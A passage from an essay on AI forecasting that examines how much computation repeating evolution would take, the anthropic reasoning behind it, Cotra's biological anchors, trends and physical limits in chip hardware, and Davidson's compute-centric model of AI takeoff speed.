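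| None | 50 doublings, 100 years | 60 doublings, 121 years | 93 doublings, 188 years |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 33 doublings, 67 years | 43 doublings, 87 years | 76 doublings, 154 years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 17 doublings, 34 years | 27 doublings, 54 years | 60 doublings, 121 years |
| 25 orders of magnitude | no wait | no wait | 10 doublings, 20 years |

If a search needed 25 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution did, the K computer could have evolved human-level intelligence in 2012 using simple neuron models, provided someone had known how to set up the search. If it needed only five orders of magnitude less, there would not be enough computing power until about 2099. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the efficiency of the search, which is a matter of software. Designing an efficient search would require understanding a good deal about intelligence, which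 the argument was meant to do without.

Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings in computing power would be large enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms work. They turned instead to the vaguer argument from problem difficulty, which still depends on the premise that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is not good evidence about how hard it is to evolve, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet where it had evolved. Sonar doesn't have this problem, since people could exist on a planet without it. If sonar were nearly impossible to evolve, they would expect to live on such a planet, so the existence of bats is good evidence that it isn't.

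Shulman and Bostrom compare two possible universes. In one, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilization that studies its own past finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no one to observe that outcome.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and there are two main rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers of some suitable kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that a person's own existence is evidence for theories with more observers.

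A thought experiment shows how SSA and SIA differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. One of them wonders how the coin landed. On SSA alone, the chances are even, because there would have been people wondering in either case. If she then learns that her room is one of the first ten, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, since everyone has such a room after heads but only one person in a hundred does after tails. With SIA, she starts out favouring tails by a hundred to one, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that her room is one of the first ten cancels this, leaving the chances even.

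A universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers in humanity's position, so SIA favours it by a factor of around 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no fossil evidence could outweigh. The late arrival of people on Earth and the absence of visible aliens count against extremely easy evolution, but not by nearly enough to make extremely hard evolution likely. Many people distrust SIA because it settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence. It also requires anyone who sees any chance at all that there are infinitely many observers like themselves to become certain that there are.

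Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the mere fact that humans evolved is not evidence here, because in either universe all evolved intelligent beings would observe that they had evolved. Other facts still count as evidence, as long as people could have existed without them.

The intelligence of octopuses and crows is a fact of this kind. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with hardly any nervous system. Its descendants evolved learning, memory and tool use in several separate branches. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have existed even if Betty's ancestors had never become clever, so it would be surprising for that much intelligence to have evolved more than once if it required extraordinary luck.

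This evidence has limits. Octopus brains may work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat every human player and be useless for anything else. The evolution of the worm may itself have been unlikely, since it already had neurons, which evolved only once on Earth, and perhaps some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. No other surviving branch has reached the human level either, though this is weaker evidence because the first species to get there tends to take over and prevent others from following.

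The timing of evolution offers a second kind of evidence. Suppose someone has one hour to open several combination locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about the successful attempts. In those attempts, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years both open in a fraction of an hour, and take about the same time on average. Very hard steps therefore end up roughly evenly spaced, and the time left at the end is about as long as the gaps between them.

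Earth probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of some 5.5 billion, so people appeared about four fifths of the way through. If intelligence needed *n* very hard steps, then among planets that complete them all, the share that finish at least this early is roughly 0.8 to the power *n*. That is 21 percent for seven steps and about 1 percent for twenty, which practically rules out hundreds of hard steps. But if intelligence usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared long ago. Shulman took the timing to mean that intelligence isn't very easy to evolve, and that it took between zero and seven hard steps, probably no more than one of them since the first primates.

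But timing limits only the number of hard steps. It gives almost no evidence of how hard each one was, since the million-year lock and the ten-hour lock take about the same time if opened in time. A single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ would fit the record.

The more evolution depended on luck, the more computing power it would take to repeat. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a thousand, an engineer should expect to simulate about a thousand planets. That takes a thousand times the computing power, or about twenty more years of waiting for hardware to improve. If it succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no conceivable computer would be enough.

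Only some of the luck would have to be repeated, though. If the hard steps were the origin of life and the first complex cells, a simulation that starts with neurons skips them. An engineer could also save the simulation after each success and retry from there. If two lucky steps each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, starting from scratch every time would take about a million complete runs. Retrying from the first success would take the equivalent of about a thousand, provided the engineer recognized that success. The octopuses and crows are the most useful evidence here because their evolution covers the stretch an engineer would have to simulate, from simple nervous systems to clever animals. The argument is still weakest for the last stretch, up to human intelligence.

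### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra used an estimate similar to Shulman and Bostrom's as one part of a much larger forecast for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train an AI that could transform the economy. She started from several biological quantities, which she called anchors, and adjusted each one. The largest was the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons.

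She puts the start of the process about 600 million years ago and rounds its length to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the computation going on at any one time she uses nematodes, because most ancestors over that period were probably tiny. About 10²¹ nematodes at 10,000 FLOP/s each make 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Multiplying the two gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. (Other figures are in circulation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, has 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's own number is 10⁴¹.)

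Cotra's figure is an amount of computation, while Shulman and Bostrom's are speeds, so comparing them requires a conversion. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a computer running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is very close to Cotra's total. The published low end of 10³¹ FLOP/s would give a total hundreds of times lower than Cotra's. The close match at 10³⁴ FLOP/s is partly luck, because one estimate counts the neurons of insects and the other counts the nervous systems of worms. Both also assume that neurons take little computation to simulate. With the most detailed neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's total would be ten orders of magnitude higher.

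Cotra didn't think evolution was the best guide. She gave about a 90 percent chance that the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP, or some smaller amount, would be enough, and about an 80 percent chance that the amount needed to train a very large neural network on long tasks would be enough. That leaves only about 10 percent for the evolution anchor. The remaining 10 percent was for the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would be too little. She thought someone could defend 25 percent for that, but not 50.

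She thought her estimate could be too high because natural populations are larger than an efficient search needs and because survival is a noisy test of ability. It could also be too low because it leaves out evolution before neurons appeared, and because simulating the workings of the simplest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their few nerve cells. She assumed that these errors roughly cancel, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

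Her other anchors were far lower. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP from birth to age 32, seventeen orders of magnitude less than evolution. Her estimates for training large neural networks, the kind of AI now in general use, had middle values between 10³¹ and 10³⁸. Estimates based on biology alone therefore vary enormously depending on which part of it one chooses to copy.

According to the essay *Biological Anchors*, the whole forecast gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. The evolution anchor had little effect on those dates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the high and low anchors nearly cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a network about as powerful as a human brain, hardly changes the result. The dates now look too late mainly because Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30 percent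 a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Over six years, that is a gain of about 700-fold rather than fivefold. She had warned that she had done very little research on her growth estimate. Shulman and Bostrom could not put a number on the equivalent quantity in their own estimate, the savings from better search.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks all such anchors are useless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue written in 2021, he imagines someone who has added up the computation of every brain in evolutionary history, got about 10⁴³ operations, and announced that AI isn't coming any time soon. (Yudkowsky says he has forgotten the exact figure.)

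Yudkowsky replies that evolution and AI developers use computation so differently that nobody can infer how much one needs from how much the other needed. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI must also need 20 watts, or that it should have arrived as soon as engineers could supply a computer with that much power. People easily see that this comparison is silly because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, and Yudkowsky thinks the computation comparison looks reasonable only because of this ignorance.

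He adds that the error is predictably an overestimate of the computing power needed. Re-running evolution appeals to people because it requires no idea of how to design a mind, but for the same reason it needs about the most computing power of any method. Knowledge tends to accumulate, so the computing power needed by the most efficient known method keeps falling. People in 2006 could expect a better method to come along without foreseeing which one it would be.

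This seems right as an objection to treating evolution's total as the middle of a forecast, with errors equally likely on both sides. It has much less force against an upper bound, which is what Shulman and Bostrom wanted. If one method is known to work with a given amount of computation, the least demanding method can't need more, however differently it uses computers. The 20-watt comparison doesn't change that. Cotra also partly addressed the objection by giving this anchor little weight and allowing for amounts far below evolution's total, though she still centred the anchor on that total.

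Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make forecasts based on measured computation irrelevant. That hasn't happened so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that progress since 2020 came largely from bigger data centres and measurable efficiency gains, and that no change of method was deep enough to make the old measurements stop working. The review still credits him with expecting AI earlier than Cotra did.

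### How far trained networks have gone on less

Developers found a method that needs less computing power than evolution. They train a neural network by calculating which small change to each of its internal numbers would reduce its errors, then changing all the numbers at once. Evolution makes random changes, and each animal provides little more information than whether it left offspring.

Training AI systems has taken far less computation than evolution did. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which Cotra observed is less than one second of evolution's computation. If the same amount of computation produced the same capability in both, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably similar to tiny jellyfish. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly fifty seconds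 of evolution by Cotra's figures. Systems trained with about this much computation write working software and do tasks that take skilled people hours.

Language models need less computing power than repeating evolution would, partly because they learn from text that people wrote and so start with the products of human brains and culture. A population of simulated worms would have nothing of the kind. The success of trained networks therefore doesn't show that Shulman and Bostrom overestimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution. Repeating it could still take 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year, or far more, and nobody has any reason to do it.

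Their estimate is an upper limit on the computing power needed to reach human-level AI by one route, repeating evolution. It holds only if evolution on Earth wasn't very lucky, if a simulated world that takes little computing power is good enough, and if the neuron model leaves out nothing that matters. If all this is true, human-level AI needs no more than about 10⁴¹ FLOP with simple model neurons, or about 10⁵¹ with detailed ones. Today's largest training runs are more than fourteen orders of magnitude below the lower figure. The limit is equally compatible with human-level AI needing ten times the computing power of today's largest runs or a trillion times, so "more than a century of Moore's law" can't be used to forecast when it will arrive.

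## How many hardware doublings to expect

Shulman and Bostrom converted doublings into years by assuming that computing power doubles about every two years, as it had in the years before 2012. People call this Moore's law, but they use the name for at least four quantities, which now grow at very different rates. Sixty doublings would take 120 years at the slowest of the four rates and 26 years at the fastest.

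### Four trends with one name

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual figure for transistors per chip, a doubling every two years, and studies how much research it takes to keep that pace. The other figures in the table come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2 years | 2020 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.7 years | data for 2023 to 2025 |
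| World's total AI computing power | about 9 months | November 2026 |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 5.2 months | November 2026 |

Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar doubles every 1.4 to 2.3 years, averaging over the AI chips that companies bought each quarter. The estimate covers only three years, which is a short period because the gains come in bursts. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate purchases. But a longer comparison gives nearly the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, or one doubling every 1.7 years. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. So the two-year doubling that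 Shulman and Bostrom assumed has held up well, if it means computing power per dollar.

Part of a chip's price is the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large margin. If competition cut that margin, buyers would get a one-time drop in the price of computing, even without better chips.

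The world's total AI computing power is usually given in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. It passed 15 million in January 2026, and those chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI then estimated that the total was doubling every seven months. By November, the group reported growth of 2.6-fold over the past year, or a doubling about every nine months. Sales growth has slowed too. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. There are hints of further slowing, but this could be a lull before the next generation of chips.

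### How much of the growth is money

Most of the growth in the largest training runs has come from spending. Epoch AI splits the growth since 2018 into three parts: each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and got 1.41 times as much speed from each chip. Developers have to pay for the extra chips and longer runs, and the faster chips also cost more. A GB300 sells for about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did, adjusted for inflation.

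Run length is the part closest to its limit. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and software. It also estimates that the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. The other two parts alone give growth of about 2.4-fold a year, or a doubling every ten months. The world's stock of AI chips is growing at almost exactly that rate, and in the long run training can't outgrow the stock.

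The compute used in the largest training run could grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while, because one run uses a small share of that stock. At their rated 16-bit speed, the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 could have done all of Grok 4's training in about nine hours. A nine-month run on all of them would have been about 700 times as large. No developer can obtain every chip, and chips in real use run well below their rated speed, but using a larger share of existing chips for one run could still provide a few doublings.

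Spending also has a ceiling. By the first quarter of 2026, investment in data centres, their hardware and their networks had doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of US output, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Spending the country's entire output on data centres would be 71 times as much, or about six more doublings. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy. The 1.4 percent is rough because Epoch AI attributes all computer spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend to AI.

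The practical limit on spending is far below total economic output. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep going. This needn't stop growth soon. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI concluded in a study of the company that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers. But spending can't triple every year for another decade unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

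### Better software

Software may be improving faster than hardware and spending combined, though nobody has measured it well. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that the computation needed to train a model of fixed ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the best guess, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 3.6 months, and the range runs from about two months to a year. In 2025 Forethought used a slower estimate, a doubling every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That older estimate left out everything developers do to a model after its initial training on text, so the difference doesn't show that progress sped up.

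One way to estimate the rate is to compare how much computation it took to train older and newer models with similar test scores. Training computation is known for few such models, so the estimates can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year.

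The sources of the measured gains are also unclear. Better training data, including text written by larger models, seems to account for many of them. DistilBERT, an early language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with 3 percent of the training computation. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the computation used to train BERT. Imitating a stronger model also doesn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest.

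Other gains depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. If this is right, much of the apparent progress of recent years came from running a few old inventions on bigger computers, and would slow down if computers stopped getting bigger. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of 10²³.

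Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 took, and a year later trains another with five times as much, 2.5 × 10²⁷. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold in that year, the second run is equivalent to 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the first run's efficiency. Effective compute has then grown 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings in one year. With a twofold gain in efficiency it would have grown 10-fold, and with a fiftyfold gain, 250-fold. If the developer's budget had stayed flat, cheaper chips would have increased training compute 1.49-fold instead of fivefold, and a tenfold gain in efficiency would have brought the growth in effective compute to about 15-fold. That last figure is probably too high, because some of the efficiency gain wouldn't have appeared without the larger run.

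Only more physical computation or a more efficient search can narrow the gap in the evolutionary estimate. The other gains counted in effective compute don't help, because they apply to training neural networks, mostly on text. A better way of filtering web pages, for example, doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate 10²⁵ neurons.

### What limits the chips

Chips can't keep improving indefinitely, because every operation uses energy and turns it into heat. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient the present kind of digital chip could become.

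Ho and colleagues start from Landauer's principle. A chip that erases one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (They print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is *kT* without the ln 2, but this doesn't affect their result.) Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. An operation on 4-bit numbers, about the lowest precision useful in AI, requires switching between 30 and 3,000 transistors.

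The wires between transistors now probably waste more energy than the transistors do. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length and to the square of the voltage, so the two main ways to save energy are to lower the voltage and shorten the wires. Chips run at about 0.7 volts today, and Ho and colleagues think 0.1 is the practical minimum, because at much lower voltages a transistor that is off is too hard to tell from one that is on. Wires get shorter only if transistors get smaller. In the manufacturing process called "3 nanometre", neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart, and the industry's 2022 roadmap expects this to fall only to 38 by 2037. If density rises with the square of that shrinkage, it grows 1.6-fold in about fifteen years, less than one doubling, unless chipmakers stack transistors in layers. Ho and colleagues allow for much smaller transistors than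 the roadmap does, since the size of atoms doesn't limit transistors until far below 38 nanometres.

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so this is equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement (2.3 orders of magnitude, or just under eight doublings). The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Energy efficiency has lately doubled every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the limit in about 21 years, in the mid-2040s.

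The limit also sets a minimum price for computing. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free and reached the efficiency limit, the same work would still take about $15 of electricity. So at constant energy prices, a dollar could eventually buy about 2,300 times as much computing as in 2023. That is eleven doublings, or about 19 years at the current rate.

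Ho and colleagues' analysis does not cover radically different hardware such as analogue, optical or reversible computing. Reversible computing would recover most of the energy instead of losing it as heat, and could in principle get far below their limit, but engineers would have to redesign chips substantially.

A shortage of power stations or factories could slow growth long before the mid-2040s. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. About 70 percent of the growth in capacity has therefore come from drawing more electricity. Known building plans imply somewhat slower growth. The largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million in January 2028, when the recent trend would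 give nearly 6 million. Epoch AI may have missed larger sites, since its data cover less than half of the world's AI computing.

Chips also need memory, and the Federal Reserve (2026) describes the fast memory that AI uses as a constraint that is starting to bind. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard type of working memory, and dominate production of the fast kind. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory also takes around 500 times as much energy as doing one operation on it, according to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, so a chip has to reuse each number many times to be efficient.

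Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the steady two-year doubling depended on an ever larger research effort. Density doubled about 22 times over that period, which means the number of researchers needed doubled about once for every five doublings of density. If the same relationship continued, eight more doublings would take nearly three times as many researchers as now, and fifty would take about 700 times as many. Human researchers could supply the first increase but hardly the second, though AI might do much of the work.

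### The gap since 2012

In 2012, computing speed would have had to double 50 times from the K computer's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to reach Shulman and Bostrom's published low estimate, 60 times for the recomputed low estimate, and 93 times for the high estimate.

Measuring how much of this has closed takes some care, because AI chips and supercomputers are rated on different kinds of operation. The standard supercomputer rating, published by TOP500 (2026), uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. AI chips mostly work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which they can multiply much faster. An H100 is rated at nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, while the H200, a version with more memory, reaches only 6.7 × 10¹³ with 32-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2's speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers is nearly 700 times the best supercomputer's 64-bit rating,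 but much of that difference comes from the shorter numbers.

The like-for-like successor to the K computer is LineShine, in Shenzhen, which took first place in June 2026 with 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is 220 times the K computer's speed, or almost eight doublings in fourteen years. Counting Colossus 2's 16-bit operations instead would give about seventeen doublings. It is unclear which count is right here, because nobody knows how precise a simulated neuron has to be. On the like-for-like measure, 42, 52 or 85 doublings remain. The table shows how long they would take at each of the current rates of supercomputer growth.

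| Rate of growth | 42 doublings (10³¹ FLOP/s) | 52 doublings (10³⁴ FLOP/s) | 85 doublings (10⁴⁴ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 84 years | 104 years | 170 years |
| Fastest supercomputer since 2012 | 76 years | 94 years | 153 years |
| Computing power per dollar | 71 years | 88 years | 145 years |
| World's total AI computing power | 32 years | 39 years | 64 years |
| Largest training runs | 18 years | 23 years | 37 years |

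The bottom two rows are not forecasts. They assume that spending keeps growing for decades, but after about six more doublings it would take up the whole US economy. The training-run rate also includes longer runs, which don't make computers faster. The upper rows are also doubtful, since they extend several decades past the point where present chip designs should reach their limit.

Energy gives a clearer idea of what is out of reach. Suppose chips reached the energy-efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, and AI used a terawatt of electricity, about a hundred times as much as at the start of 2026. Together the chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations per second, about 35 doublings above the K computer. About four of those doublings come from the switch to shorter numbers. Reaching this total would take roughly 1.5 billion chips, each drawing as much power as an H100.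 It would still fall 15 doublings short of the original 50, 25 short of the 60, and 58 short of the 93.

More power stations would not provide enough computing power to repeat evolution. Even with chips at the limit of energy efficiency, running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, or 200 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Running at 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s would take the entire output of about 900 Suns. Using 4-bit numbers would divide both figures by 16, and spreading the work over ten years would divide them by another ten. The lower figure would then roughly equal the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the higher one would still be the output of several Suns. Without these reductions, only the published low estimate of 10³¹ FLOP/s would take less power than the Earth receives in sunlight. So a straightforward repeat of evolution looks physically impossible on anything like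 present hardware, and "a century of Moore's law" was too optimistic, because Moore's law probably doesn't have a century left.

If a more efficient search needed ten orders of magnitude less computation than evolution did, which Shulman and Bostrom thought possible, the recomputed low estimate would fall from 10³⁴ to 10²⁴ FLOP/s. That is about 70 times the combined 16-bit speed of the world's AI chips in January 2026. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP/s before the end of 2030. The high estimate would fall to 10³⁴ FLOP/s, which would still be out of reach.

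## From hardware growth to the length of takeoff

Hardware affects the length of takeoff in two ways. On the way to human-level AI, each better system takes more computing power to train than the last, so AI can improve only as fast as developers get that power or learn to do without it. Once human-level AI exists, the number of chips in the world limits how many copies of it can work at once.

### Crossing a gap in computing power

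In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) treats takeoff as the period in which developers move from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He says the 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could bring AI to 5 percent, and by 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy.

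The distance is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the later AI than the earlier one. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. The length of takeoff follows by division:

years of takeoff = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The effective compute in the largest training run is software efficiency times the computation a dollar buys times the dollars spent. Because these three are multiplied, their growth rates in orders of magnitude add up. In Cotra's forecast, which Davidson built on, each doubles about every two and a half years, and together they add 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 11 years to cross at that rate. Cotra assumes that once a training run costs 1 percent of US output,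 spending grows only about as fast as the economy. Effective compute then grows by 0.26 orders of magnitude a year, and the same gap takes 15 years.

Both rates are far below recent growth. The table shows how long it would take to cross gaps of different sizes, based on Epoch AI's estimates for training runs, chip prices and software.

| What improves | Growth in effective compute per year | Gap of 1 order | Gap of 4 orders | Gap of 8 orders |
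|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips only | 1.49-fold | 6 years | 23 years | 46 years |
| Cheaper chips, more spending | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| Cheaper chips, better software | 15-fold | 0.9 years | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| All three | 50-fold | 0.6 years | 2.4 years | 4.7 years |

Suppose takeoff requires effective compute to grow by four orders of magnitude. If only chips improved, this would take about a generation. If spending grew too, it would take less than six years, but the cost of the largest training run would have to rise about a thousandfold, which nobody could afford. With better software as well, it would take 2.4 years and the cost would rise less than twentyfold. Cheaper chips would supply only about a tenth of the growth in effective compute. Across Epoch AI's range for software progress, from a twofold to a fiftyfold gain a year, takeoff would take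 between 1.7 and 4 years.

The size of the gap is even less certain, and the evidence in *Takeoff speeds report* is mixed. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size would take AI from performing a fifth of language tasks to performing all of them, a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

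Comparisons between human brains suggest a much smaller gap. A 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points, so a brain ten times as large, or about 24 successive 10 percent increases, would add about 110. That is roughly the difference between someone who can do hardly any job and someone who can do almost all of them. A neural network ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation to train, so on this comparison the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

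The brain comparison puts all abilities on one scale, as Davidson admits. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. If machines stay very good at some tasks and bad at others, AI could take over 20 percent of human work long before it could do the rest, and the gap would be wide. But handing over half a job is awkward, and if organisations find AI worth using only when it can do nearly a whole job, AI will reach the 20 percent mark late and the gap will be narrow.

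### Davidson's simulation

Dividing a gap by a growth rate assumes that the rate stays constant. Davidson's simulation lets it change as AI starts to help with research. It begins with two guesses about training with the algorithms of 2020: human-level AI would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and AI that could do 20 percent of tasks would take 10³². For each step in time, it then does the following:

1. It calculates the effective compute in the largest training run.
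2. It converts that into the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. It adds AI workers to the people and machines already doing those tasks. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three places where they work: the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research.
4. It calculates how much richer the economy has become and how much chips and software have improved, which gives the effective compute available for the next step.

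Davidson's simulation also includes a "wake up", when investors and governments realise what AI is worth. In his best-guess version, this happens once AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks. From then on, spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling.

For a gap of four orders of magnitude and no help from AI, Davidson calculated a takeoff of about 8 years by simple division. The simulation gave 12 years because it includes delays that the division leaves out. When he let AI do part of the work, the simulated takeoff fell to 5 years. He then ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible, and the median takeoff was about 3 years. Takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in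 another tenth.

The median of the random runs is lower than the best guess for two reasons. First, the gap can't be large if human-level AI needs little computation, which lowers the typical gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. Second, in some runs AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already speeding up research when takeoff begins. Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after human-level AI, though this wasn't his main subject.

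Davidson made the three-year forecast in 2023, using growth rates he called "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He was deliberately cautious in at least one of them, assuming that algorithmic efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years, although most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one or two. Epoch AI's best guess for the doubling time is now 3.6 months. If the gap is the same, faster software progress would make takeoff shorter than he forecast. The simulation also ignores delays in putting AI to work and possible shortages of training data, which would make takeoff longer.

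His thresholds also give a rough idea of whether takeoff in his sense has started. Grok 4's training run in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year since 2020, that run was worth about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about a thousandth of the 10³² FLOP at which his takeoff begins. At recent growth rates, training runs would reach that amount around the beginning of 2028. If efficiency instead rose tenfold every year, Grok 4's run was already worth half that amount, and takeoff has probably begun. Both answers depend on the figure of 10³² FLOP, which is a guess and could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

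### Why easier AI means a faster takeoff

In Davidson's model, takeoff is faster if human-level AI is easy to build, because the gap can't be wider than the distance between today's AI and human-level AI. His best guess for the gap would be two or three orders of magnitude if human-level AI took only 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and five or six if it took 10³⁸ or more. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he adds that he found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

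Easy AI would also arrive while most of the world's chips were still being used for other things, so a developer could make its largest training run much bigger without waiting for more chips to be made. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the realistic maximum for one run at about a tenth of what all the world's chips could compute in a year. With the AI chips that existed in January 2026, running at their rated speed, such a run would be about 90 times as large as Grok 4's. If the gap were that narrow, a single training run could cross it. In Davidson's most abrupt scenario, one organisation buys most of a year's output from Nvidia or from its manufacturer TSMC and uses the chips to cross the gap in one run.

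For a given difficulty of human-level AI, a shorter takeoff means that human-level AI arrives later, because weak AI that can speed up research also arrives later and people have to do more of the work without its help. When Davidson shortened takeoff in the model by two years, human-level AI arrived three years later.

### Hardware overhang

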